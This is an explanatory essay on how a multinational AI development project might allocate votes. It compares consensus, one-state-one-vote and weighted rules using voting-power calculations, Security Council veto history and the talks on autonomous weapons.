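# Voting rules for a joint AI project: consensus, one state one vote, and weighted voting

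## What a joint AI project is and why its leading state may refuse to be bound

In a joint AI project, several governments together fund and oversee the development of advanced AI. The members pool money, specialised chips, electricity and researchers to train AI systems that most of them could not train alone. Proposals usually have one member, the lead state, that contributes far more than the rest and could most plausibly go on without them. Where a proposal names the lead state, it is the United States.

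The founders of such a project have to choose a decision rule, which determines what combinations of yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. Partners have little reason to pay unless their votes can affect the outcome. The lead state wants assurance that its partners will not overrule it on a technology it considers vital to its security, and it can withdraw without that assurance. The United Nations Security Council, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have faced versions of this problem for decades, and people who think about AI projects tend to borrow from them.

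A joint project without the United States is already under way. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a laboratory that draws on public computing capacity and private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That funding is small compared with what the larger proposals envisage. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) estimated that the largest training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) possible by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars. The European project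 also has no member with the lead the United States would have in a joint project. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities by itself.

### Building AI and inspecting it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes international bodies that research, develop and distribute AI from those that make and enforce rules for it. A rulemaking body sets safety standards, helps states apply them and perhaps checks whether they comply, while companies and governments continue to build AI. Leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, raised the possibility of such a body in September 2026. It would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control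 call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

If a standard-setting body adopts a rule that one member dislikes, that member's laboratories carry on as before unless its own government acts. In a joint AI project, members vote on how to spend their money and whether to start, stop or redirect a machine they paid for together. The lead state has put in the most money and probably has the machine on its territory.

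Belfield cites discussions of an international AI megaproject from as early as 2019, and people have often called the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Three later proposals, from 2023 and 2024, are also history by now:

- The Frontier AI Collaborative, from Ho and colleagues in July 2023, would acquire or develop advanced AI through a public-private partnership and distribute it to societies that private developers serve badly.
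- The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that October, would be the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people can do.
- The US-led allied partnership, which Belfield described in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, would join the US government, allied democracies and Western companies in building very large computing clusters and training models on them.

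The most detailed recent plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which would tie votes to ownership shares. Hausenloy and colleagues describe security arrangements in detail, including biometric locks and staff contracts, but do not specify a voting rule.

Two of these plans combine building AI with regulating it. The consortium comes with a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere, and members of the Forethought project would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside it. Such bans make losing a vote worse for the leading state, because it could not then pursue its own version at home without breaking its promise.

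### What the members would have to decide

The first issue is money. Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot and, if it went well, buy a new generation of chips. His cost table has each generation of model costing roughly ten times the last, so the members would vote on a budget, see some results, and then vote on a much larger one. They would also have to commit money to chips that nobody had yet made.

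The project's members would have to decide who can join. Forethought's draft treaty classes excluding a willing applicant as a major decision, along with deciding which outside countries are "in good standing" and so receive benefits. Each new member with a vote also changes the balance of votes in every later decision.

Somebody must also approve the start of each training run, its size, and the company that carries it out. In the Forethought draft, members would need the project's approval for their own runs above 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations, a count of the calculations involved. Somebody must also decide what behaviour to train the model towards, which developers write down in a document often called a model spec. One constraint the draft suggests is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. A lead state might accept this in principle and still want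 to argue over the exact wording.

Once a model exists, the members must decide when to deploy it, who may use it and for what. They must also decide who will hold the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has a copy can run the model. Belfield considers two arrangements. The project could keep the weights and give users in member countries access through a central service, or it could transfer them securely to licensed companies and agencies in each country. A transfer would be hard to reverse, because a government that revokes a licence can't be sure that no copy remains.

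Each of these decisions has a default outcome if the members decide nothing. The next cluster doesn't get built until they agree on a budget, and the weights stay where they are until they agree to release them. Deadlock over the budget would set back a lead state in a hurry to build, but that state might be quite content with deadlock over the weights.

### The voting terms, with a nine-state example

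An invented project with nine members makes the vocabulary easier to follow. One lead state contributes 52% of the cost, and eight partners contribute 6% each. The 52% matches the share of votes that Forethought's plan gives the United States. The partners are much stronger here than in that plan, where the other eight founding members together hold only 15% of the votes and the rest are for later investors and countries in good standing.

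The simplest rule is one state, one vote, which gives each member an equal vote whatever its size or contribution. The lead state then has one vote in nine, about 11%. Under weighted voting, members hold unequal numbers of votes, usually based on what they contribute, and the lead state has 52% of the votes.

A voting rule also needs a threshold, the share of votes required to pass a proposal. A simple majority is more than half, and a supermajority is a set share above that, such as two thirds or 85%. Unanimity requires every member to vote yes. Consensus is a little looser because a proposal is adopted without a vote if no member objects, so a member with doubts can let it through by staying silent. Both give every member a veto, the power to stop a proposal alone. Other rules give a veto to only some members.

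The lead state's partners can outvote it by passing a proposal it opposes, or block it by defeating one it supports. With equal votes and a simple majority, any five partners can do either, although together they pay only 30% of the cost. Repeated failure to make decisions is usually called gridlock.

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Autumn Lockwood Payton, in a paper on how international organisations take decisions, describes voting power as the ability of states or blocs to exert control over outcomes. Voting power can also be defined more narrowly, and calculated, as the chance that a member's vote changes the result. Suppose the nine states vote by contribution and a simple majority decides. The lead state, with 52% of the votes, settles every question, so it has all the voting power and its eight partners, with 6% each, have none.

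### Belfield's argument against voting

Belfield considers whether the United States should include its allies in a frontier AI project or pursue one alone. He thinks allies would share costs and bring resources that the United States lacks, and that a project involving several governments is likely to be safer and less alarming to rivals. The drawbacks he sees are security risks and the burden of deciding and sharing jointly.

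He then considers three models. The first is consensus, which he says the UN Security Council uses, where all participating states must agree on any decision. In the second, which he says the IAEA uses in its General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, each state has one vote and a simple majority decides. In the third, which he attributes to the IMF and the World Bank, states first receive equal votes and then more according to their funding. He concludes that "all these options risk gridlock, or the US Government being outvoted". He thinks it more likely that the US government would decide and then notify or consult its partners.

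Belfield's argument is short and gives no figures. It also combines two dangers, gridlock and being outvoted, that rarely threaten the same state under the same rule. Under a consensus rule, the lead state can block any proposal, so it can't be outvoted, but other states can block what it wants. With equal votes and a simple majority, any five of the nine states can act, so gridlock is unlikely but the lead state can be outvoted. Belfield's claim is sound for the first two models if it means that each carries at least one of the dangers.

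The risks of the third model depend on how votes are allocated and what majority is required. If votes are allocated strictly by contribution and a simple majority decides, the lead state in the nine-state example wins every vote, so there is no gridlock and no risk of defeat. If the project instead allocates 5% of votes equally and 95% by contribution, the lead state's share falls from 52% to just under 50%, and the eight partners can outvote it if they all vote together. That risk is still remote, since the lead state needs only one partner's support to pass its proposals. A larger equal portion or a higher threshold would increase the risks, and Belfield doesn't say what portion or threshold he has in mind.

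His descriptions of the three institutions are simplified too. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* groups the Security Council with the IMF and the World Bank as bodies that use some form of supermajority rule, at times with vetoes or weighted votes, which is very different from a council in which everyone must agree. All three models need checking against the institutions' rules and voting records before anyone rejects them for AI. None of these institutions exists to build a technology, so even an accurate description of them may not apply well to an AI project.

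### Why the lead state's consent matters

Belfield's pessimism about voting is well founded because the lead state has an outside option, meaning something it can do if it leaves the project or never joins. The United States could leave frontier AI to its companies or start its own project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a 2024 report in which a US government commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Belfield ranks the allied partnership above both private development and a national project for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but below both for feasibility. A government with workable alternatives will accept a decision rule only if it expects to do better inside the project than outside it, even after losing some votes. Forethought gives much the same reason for offering the United States a majority of the votes, arguing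 that American dominance is the most likely result without a project anyway.

Geography gives the lead state more bargaining power. Many of the companies that design AI chips, rent out computing power and develop the leading models are American. In Belfield's proposed partnership, the clusters would be on US soil, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. If the partners voted to halt a training run there, people answerable to the US government would control the building. Forethought's proposal would put half of the computing power in the United States, to make the project more attractive to Washington, and the other half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to a kill switch, to guard against the United States seizing the data centres after AGI arrives.

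Still, the United States does not own the whole supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a few actors dominate several key steps in making AI chips, and that suppliers can physically withhold the chips from a buyer. Some of those actors are in allied countries. ASML in the Netherlands makes essential manufacturing equipment, Japanese and South Korean firms supply other steps, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this gives allies leverage, because they could slow a US-only project by withholding their contributions and put the same resources into a joint project of their own.

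He doubts the threat would get them far. East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, and he calls a project without the Americans "very much a second-best alternative". Forethought is somewhat more hopeful about the partners' position and suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. The United States would then face one set of terms instead of eight governments negotiating separately, each afraid of being left out.

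## How a voting rule sets the risks of being blocked and being outvoted

In 1962, the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the basic trade-off in choosing a voting threshold. A group may do things that a member opposes, and they called the resulting harm external costs. Getting enough members to agree also takes time and effort, which they called decision costs. If any one member could act for the whole group, decisions would be quick, but any member could be harmed by another's decision. Under unanimity, no member has to accept a decision it voted against, but each can hold out for better terms, so bargaining may drag on or fail. *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) puts the argument into mathematical form. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. If reaching decisions took no time or effort, that threshold would be unanimity.

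Posner and Alan Sykes applied this reasoning to international organisations, where the voters are states. They call the harm from losing votes exploitation costs. As the threshold rises from a bare majority to three fifths, four fifths and finally unanimity, decision costs rise because more states must agree, and exploitation costs fall because a majority can overrule fewer states. They predict that like-minded states will choose lower thresholds, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). They also expect organisations of only rich states to have lower thresholds than those that mix rich and poorer states. The United States and its wealthy allies are fairly like-minded and rich, although the members of a joint project would differ enormously in what they could do alone.

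For a lead state, exploitation costs come from being outvoted, and much of the decision costs come from being blocked. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) gives an example of each risk. In March 2011, France wanted a coalition outside NATO to keep political control of the military campaign in Libya. Turkey, which was not in the coalition, wanted NATO to take over and used the alliance's consensus rule to block operational planning. The risk of being outvoted arose in the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced aluminium ore. Australia was the only developed country among the founders and expected to be in the minority under majority voting. It asked for unanimity, and the others agreed because they wanted Australia to join.

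Founders can also reduce the harm of being outvoted, without raising the threshold, by making it easy to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those with majority or weighted voting than in those that decide unanimously. They see a free right of exit as insurance for weak states, which might otherwise fear joining and then having stronger members change the policy. In an AI project, however, a partner that withdrew might leave behind the chips it had paid for.

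### What existing organisations have chosen

Blake and Payton compiled a dataset of the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They sort the rules into majority voting with equal votes, unanimity, and weighted voting. About 45% of the organisations use majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to Forethought's rounded figures from their table. Nine of the 266 had no rule when they were founded. An organisation can have several bodies with different rules, so Blake and Payton record only the rule that its highest body first adopted for ordinary substantive decisions.

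The unanimity figure includes organisations that decide by consensus. In the conference draft *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) separates the two rules in a dataset of 219 organisations and finds that more than 40% used consensus by 2012, while strict unanimity was the rarest rule. Consensus was the main rule in about 27% of the organisations founded between 1945 and 1989, and in 60% of those founded from 1990 to 2012. Much of the apparent preference for unanimity is therefore a preference for deciding without a vote.

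Blake and Payton then asked which features of an organisation go with which rule. In their statistical model, a bank or fund is 76 percentage points more likely to use weighted voting than an otherwise similar organisation. For bodies that regulate a single commodity the increase is 30 points, and having a major power among the founders adds another 8. They argue that a bank is useless without its large depositors, and a commodity body without the main producers, so these states can insist on extra votes as a condition of joining. Security organisations are 48 points more likely to use unanimity. For an organisation with none of these special features, the estimated probability of unanimity falls from roughly one half with about five founders to about a quarter with 15, and is close to zero above 40.

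A joint AI project would combine several of these features. Like a bank, it would depend on a large contributor, which favours weighted votes. It would also affect its members' security and might have only nine founders, and both favour unanimity. The data don't show which influence would be stronger. They also record what founders were willing to sign, and a rule that founders like can still work badly. In a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, cited in Forethought's overview, around 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations thought bodies that decide by consensus were worse at solving problems.

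### Majority decisions without a police force

The trade-off between being blocked and being outvoted assumes that members carry out what the group decides. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, drop this assumption because nobody can force a sovereign government to comply. In their model, states vote repeatedly on whether to act together, and an action works only if all of them take part. Every state benefits equally, but the burden of taking part is low for some and high for others, and no state knows in advance which it will face on a future issue. A state that loses a vote can refuse to take part, but then cooperation ends for good.

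In an invented example, joint action gives each of three states a benefit of 10 and costs 5 for a state in favour and 14 for a state against. Each state is equally likely to be either. If two are in favour, acting leaves them 5 better off each and the third state 4 worse off. The group gains overall, so majority rule is the best rule as long as everyone complies. It brings each state an average of 1.375 per decision, compared with 0.625 under unanimity. But the outvoted state could avoid its loss of 4 by refusing to comply. It will comply only if it expects future decisions to be worth at least 4 to it, which here means valuing each decision at no less than about 74% of the one before it. If governments care less about the future than that, outvoted states won't comply with majority rule, and unanimity is the best rule they can sustain.

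In this model, only unanimity removes the temptation to refuse to comply, because no state can then lose a vote. A state that loses under a two-thirds rule gains just as much by refusing as one that loses under a simple majority. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule is either unanimity or the majority that would be best with perfect enforcement, and never a threshold in between. In Buchanan and Tullock, by contrast, the trade-off is gradual, and a somewhat higher threshold always gives somewhat more protection.

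Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable and the organisation takes decisions often, because future cooperation is then worth more. It is also easier to sustain when members tend to agree. Agreement makes unanimous votes easier to get too, but it also raises the total value of staying in the organisation, which gives a state that loses a vote more reason to comply. Payments from winners to losers also help, up to a point. If some issues matter much more than others, the best arrangement can be unanimity for the sensitive ones and majority rule for the rest. Maggi and Morelli point to the European Union, which decides most matters by majority but requires unanimity for foreign and security policy.

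An AI project would probably face a few very large decisions, such as whether to start a training run, and many small ones about staff, suppliers and schedules. By this reasoning, its members could leave the small decisions to a majority, but a majority vote on a training run would be much harder to enforce. However, the model treats all members as equals and assumes that one refusal can stop the action. Neither assumption holds when the lead state has most of the equipment on its territory, because it could continue without a reluctant partner but the partners could hardly continue without it. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (2022) extends the analysis to unequal members, again with no outside enforcer, and finds fixed voting weights efficient if the members are very patient.

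### Counting the votes

A simple method for quantifying these risks assumes that each member votes yes or no with equal chance, independently of the others. With n members, there are then 2<sup>n</sup> equally likely combinations of votes. The sociologist James Coleman proposed calculating the share of these combinations that pass a proposal, which he called the power of a collectivity to act. This share falls as the threshold rises, so it gives a rough measure of how prone a rule is to gridlock.

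The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the chance, under the same assumption, that a single member's vote is decisive. This is voting power in the narrow sense introduced earlier. The measure is named after Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, who developed it separately.

Take a lead state and two partners, with one vote each and a simple majority. The partners can vote in four ways:

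- Both vote yes. The proposal passes whatever the lead state does, so a lead state that votes no is outvoted.
- Both vote no. The proposal fails whatever the lead state does, so a lead state that votes yes is blocked.
- The first votes yes and the second no, or the other way round. In these two cases the lead state decides the result.

The lead state is therefore outvoted a quarter of the time when it opposes a proposal, blocked a quarter of the time when it supports one, and decisive half the time. If it also votes by coin toss, it opposes half of all proposals and supports the other half, so its overall chance of being outvoted is one eighth, and so is its overall chance of being blocked.

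The same sorting works for any number of members and any weights, provided that an extra yes vote never causes a proposal to fail. Whatever the partners do, the proposal either passes anyway, fails anyway or depends on the lead state. There is no fourth possibility, so the three chances add up to one, and

**chance outvoted + chance blocked = 1 − the lead state's voting power.**

Voting power thus determines the total of the two risks, and Coleman's measure determines how that total is divided between them. When the outcome depends on the lead state's vote, a proposal passes half the time and fails half the time, so these cases add equally to its chances of passing and failing. Any difference between those chances comes from the cases where the lead state's vote can't change the outcome, which are also the only cases where it can be blocked or outvoted. The chance of being blocked therefore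 exceeds the chance of being outvoted by exactly as much as the chance of a proposal failing exceeds the chance of it passing. When a rule makes proposals hard to pass, most of the lead state's risk is of being blocked.

Here are five possible rules for the same three states:

| Rule | Proposal passes | Lead outvoted, if it votes no | Lead blocked, if it votes yes | Lead's voting power | Each partner's voting power |
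|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Unanimity | 12.5% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Lead plus at least one partner | 37.5% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Lead alone, or both partners together | 62.5% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Lead alone | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Moving from a simple majority to unanimity halves the lead state's voting power. The state can no longer be outvoted, but its chance of being blocked triples. A government concerned only with avoiding hostile decisions would consider this an improvement, but one in a hurry to build something might not.

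The third rule, which gives only the lead state a veto, serves that state much better. It can never be outvoted and needs the support of only one partner to pass a proposal. The fourth rule removes the risk of being blocked instead. The lead state can always go ahead, but its two partners can also act without its agreement if they vote together. Each partner has a voting power of 25% under both rules, although the partners can jointly block a proposal under the third and pass one under the fourth. An ally that mainly fears a reckless training run would prefer the third rule, because the two partners can prevent the run by both voting no.

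Only the last rule removes both risks. If the lead state's voting power is 100%, the result always follows its vote, and a partner's vote can never change it. Any rule that gives even one partner some voting power leaves the lead state some chance of being outvoted or blocked. Belfield's complaint about consensus, equal votes and weighted votes therefore applies to every rule that gives partners any voting power, so it can't be a reason to reject those three models in particular.

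His preferred arrangement, in which Washington decides and consults its partners, has the same formal result as the last row of the table. So does weighted voting in the nine-state example, where the lead state holds 52% of the votes and so decides every simple-majority vote. A lead state that wants partners with real votes has to accept some risk, and can choose only how much and which kind. That still leaves a lot to negotiate, since the total ranges from 25% to 75% across the first four rules in the table.

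### What happens if the vote fails

A voting threshold protects the default outcome, which is whatever happens if too few members vote to change it. Suppose the nine states have one vote each and need six votes to start a training run. Of the 512 possible combinations of votes, 130 have at least six yes votes, so the run starts in 25% of them. If the run instead goes ahead unless six members vote to stop it, 130 combinations stop it and it continues in the other 382, or 75%. The run goes ahead in about three times as many combinations under the second rule, even though the members, votes and threshold are the same.

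The difference is larger still for a lead state that is set on having the run. If six votes are needed to start, its partners block it about 64% of the time. If six are needed to stop, they outvote it about 14% of the time. A partner that considers the run dangerous is better off under the first rule, where it needs three other states to vote no with it, than under the second, where it needs five others to vote to stop. With a simple majority of the nine states, the default would make no difference, because five votes decide the matter either way. The default matters more as the threshold rises, so agreeing on a high supermajority settles little until members also agree whether it is needed to start a run or to stop one.

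The World Trade Organization uses this device when settling disputes. Forethought notes that a panel's final decision takes effect unless there is a consensus against it. The losing country therefore can't block a ruling alone, as it could under an ordinary consensus rule. It would have to persuade every other country to object too, including the one that won.

In a separate proposal for controlling advanced chips, Belfield describes hardware that could block AI training runs by default. The chips for a run would work only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which he compares to distributing a veto. He intends this to make stolen or diverted chips useless, but in a joint project it would also let each partner prevent a run by doing nothing. If each signature covered only a few weeks of the run, and the chips then stopped until all the parties signed again, supporters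 would need to win the same vote repeatedly, and a single partner with new worries could end the run halfway through.

Funding can work in the same way without special hardware. Blake and Payton observe that many international policies provide for expiry, renewal or revision, which gives dissatisfied states a chance to reopen them. A one-year budget puts the burden of winning a vote on those who want to continue, while a budget that renews automatically shifts that burden to those who want to stop.

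### Real votes are not coin tosses

These calculations treat each government's vote as a coin toss, but governments have interests and alliances, and they watch how others vote. The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues made a similar objection in 2004 to applying such measures to elections. If voters tossed coins, large electorates would split almost exactly in half, and they don't. Gould notes that the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis regard the use of these measures for votes in the European Union as misguided. Their own work emphasises the procedures through which proposals reach a vote.

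Alliances can change the figures a great deal. In the earlier example of three states with equal votes and a simple majority, the lead state loses only when both partners oppose it. If each partner separately sides with it four times out of five, its chance of losing is 4%, whichever way it votes. If each sides with it only one time in five, the chance is 64%. The identity between the two risks and voting power also fails, because it requires the partners to vote independently of the lead state. With friendly partners the lead state usually wins, but mostly on proposals that would have gone the same way without its vote. If they always agreed with it, it would face neither risk under any rule. Belfield's worry is therefore a good deal weaker for close allies than the table suggests, at least on questions where their views are close.

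The usual reply is that the measure deliberately leaves out politics and describes only the rule. It shows what a rule would do for a member whose future disagreements are unknown. Founders face some of that uncertainty. They may know that a partner agrees with Washington about China today, but they can't know how a future government of that country will vote on releasing a model that doesn't exist yet. Alliances shift, and the voting rule is usually hard to change once adopted.

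Formal voting rules affect decisions even when members rarely vote. Gould reports that Dennis Leech, who calculated voting power in the IMF, argued that countries seldom call for a vote there because they already know how strong each side would be. Blake and Payton cite the Inter-American Development Bank, where members settle most matters by consensus, but sponsors have withdrawn loan proposals that would not have had enough support in a formal vote.

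Agenda control is harder for the measure to capture, although the calculation can include part of it. Suppose three states decide by simple majority, but only the lead state may put proposals to a vote. It effectively has a veto, because it can withhold any proposal it opposes, but it still needs one partner's support to pass a proposal. This is the third rule in the table. The partners' voting power falls from 50% to 25%, although their votes still count the same on paper. A partner reading the draft treaty would need to check who may make proposals as carefully as the voting threshold.

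A yes-or-no count leaves out the chance to shape the proposal. A lead state that drafts the budget can add a data centre in one partner's country to win the single vote it needs, then do the same for the other partner the next year. It would seldom be blocked, even if the coin tosses suggest otherwise. The partners might still gain a lot, since the lead state has to offer one of them something every time.

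The count also treats every lost vote as equally bad, whether the issue is the location of an office or the release of model weights. Posner and Sykes discuss quadratic voting, which would take the strength of members' preferences into account. Each member buys votes on an issue at a price equal to the square of the number it wants, so one vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A partner with a great deal at stake in one decision could spend heavily on it and save on the others. The rising price would restrain a rich lead state, but that state could still outspend everyone else if members paid in money instead of an equal allowance of credits. Posner and Sykes think the system could in theory reconcile efficient decisions with protection for members, but may be too new or unusual for organisations to adopt soon.

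## Consensus and the veto: the UN Security Council

Five of the UN Security Council's fifteen members can each block a resolution alone, but the other ten can be outvoted, so the Council is not the consensus body that Belfield describes. For a lead state, sharing a project with one or two other veto holders is very different from sharing it with eight.

### What Article 27 requires

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each of the fifteen members one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes, while all other decisions need nine votes that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members".

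Since its early years, the Council has let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains, although that phrase, read literally, would let an abstention block them. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. Staying away doesn't stop a resolution either. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, and in its absence the Council called on UN members to help defend South Korea. A permanent member must therefore vote against a draft to veto it. According to the UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015), such a vote counts as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass.

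The vote of November 1990 on using force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait shows how far the Council's voting rule is from consensus. Twelve members voted yes, Cuba and Yemen voted no, and China abstained rather than use its veto. Either Cuba or Yemen could have stopped the resolution under a consensus rule, but it passed under Article 27. A resolution can pass with as many as six elected members voting against it, and Article 25 of the Charter commits all UN members, including those that voted no, to carry out the Council's decisions. The elected members have some protection as a group, because any seven of them can defeat a proposal by withholding their votes.

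The lower threshold for procedural decisions stops a permanent member from preventing a meeting. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) describes how Russia objected on 17 September 2026 to the agenda item under which the Council was about to discuss Iran. The meeting went ahead and reached a vote, where Russia had to use its veto in public. In 1945 the great powers claimed that they could also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural, but none has pressed that claim for decades.

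Forethought notes that the permanent members insisted on the veto and everyone else insisted on the supermajority. When smaller states attacked the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter and told them they would be doing the same if they defeated the veto. The threat worked because the United States, like the lead state in an AI project, could do without an agreement. The founders also made the rule very hard to change, since all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

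### How much voting power a veto gives

The Council's fifteen members can vote yes or no in 32,768 combinations. A substantive proposal passes only if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes, which happens in 848 of them, or 2.6%. By the coin-toss measure from the previous section, the Council has very little power to act.

A permanent member's vote is decisive in 5.2% of cases and an elected member's in 0.5%. These figures are usually scaled so that all fifteen add up to 100%, which gives each permanent member about 16.7% and each elected member about 1.7%. The five permanent members together then hold 83% of the voting power with a third of the votes. These shares don't show how rarely any one member's vote is decisive. A permanent member has ten times the voting power of an elected member, but nearly all of it is power to block proposals. It can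 block any proposal alone, while a proposal it supports still fails about 95% of the time.

These figures leave out abstention. If each permanent member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, and each elected member is still equally likely to vote yes or no, the share of proposals that pass rises from 2.6% to 4.0%. Real drafts pass far more often. In 2024 the Council adopted 46 resolutions, and permanent members vetoed seven drafts. Diplomats negotiate a text for days or weeks before a vote, and they seldom bring one forward without a good idea of what the permanent members will do. Much of the Council's work is also routine, such as renewing a peacekeeping mission that nobody wants to end.

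### The record of vetoes

By 7 April 2026, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). There are more vetoes than blocked proposals because two or three members sometimes veto the same one. Over the same period, the Council adopted more than 2,800 resolutions.

| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946 to April 2026 | Of these, since 1990 |
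|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

*Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* cautions that veto totals need adjusting before they show how often a state has blocked action on peace and security. The Soviet total includes 51 vetoes of applications to join the UN, some of them repeat vetoes of the same country, such as Japan in 1952 and 1955.

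Permanent members also use the veto much more on some subjects than on others. Security Council Report's *The Veto* lists three motives: defending national interests, upholding a tenet of foreign policy, and promoting a single issue of particular importance to the state. The American record since 1990 fits this. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list shows that most American vetoes in that period concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and that the United States went years without vetoing anything else. A lead state in an AI project might likewise accept hundreds of decisions on suppliers and schedules and use its veto only on model weights.

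But vetoes have also blocked US proposals, most recently over Iran. In September 2026 the United States proposed a one-year extension of the mandate of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour, two more than necessary, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained (Lederer 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The proposal failed because Russia and China voted against it. Their votes bring the total number of vetoes since 1946 to at least 322.

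The sanctions survived because they had a different default outcome. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the lifted sanctions would return automatically if a party complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism in 2025, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it. The experts' mandate had an expiry date, so renewing it required nine votes and no veto, and the veto ended it after the sanctions had returned. Russia does not accept that the sanctions have any legal basis.

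Counts of vetoes miss the drafts that sponsors abandon because they expect a veto. Nobody has a full record of these, since many are only discussed in private meetings. In March 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain withdrew a draft on Iraq after France said it would vote against it. They probably also lacked the nine votes needed to pass it, so even this well-known case is hard to attribute to the veto alone. France could block the Council's approval but could not stop American and British forces, which invaded within days.

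### Ways round a veto

In November 1950, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution to get around the veto. If a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly may take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including the use of force. Nine Council members can call an emergency session for this purpose, and no permanent member can veto the decision because it is procedural.

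Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Two days later the Council voted eleven to one to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. Russia voted against but couldn't block the session, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. On 2 March the Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. The vote isolated Russia and probably helped governments that wanted to justify sanctions at home. But the demand wasn't binding, because the Assembly can only recommend, and Russian troops stayed in Ukraine.

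Since April 2022, the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the meeting that followed the vetoes in September. It took place five days after the experts' mandate ran out. China's representative defended the country's vote and blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. The European Union's delegate replied that no state should keep the Council from working properly. The Assembly's president was then to send the Council a summary.

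An AI project could easily copy either device. For example, it might require a member that uses a veto to explain itself to the other heads of government within a week. This would make frivolous vetoes embarrassing, but it would do little for partners who wanted the lead state to halt a training run, because the lead state could ignore a recommendation from eight governments.

### When one objection is enough: the talks on autonomous weapons

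The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, is a better example of consensus in Belfield's sense. Any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. For years they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The UN secretary-general wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference in November was the last real chance to meet that deadline.

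ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the United States then proposed five more years of discussion, aimed at optional guidelines. Russia blocked formal negotiations from opening all week and shut out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates talked informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the countries pressing for rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

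At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise. Over the next two years the parties will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The text does not commit the parties to making the instrument legally binding. Some negotiators thought the compromise was better than nothing because it showed that the process could still produce an agreement.

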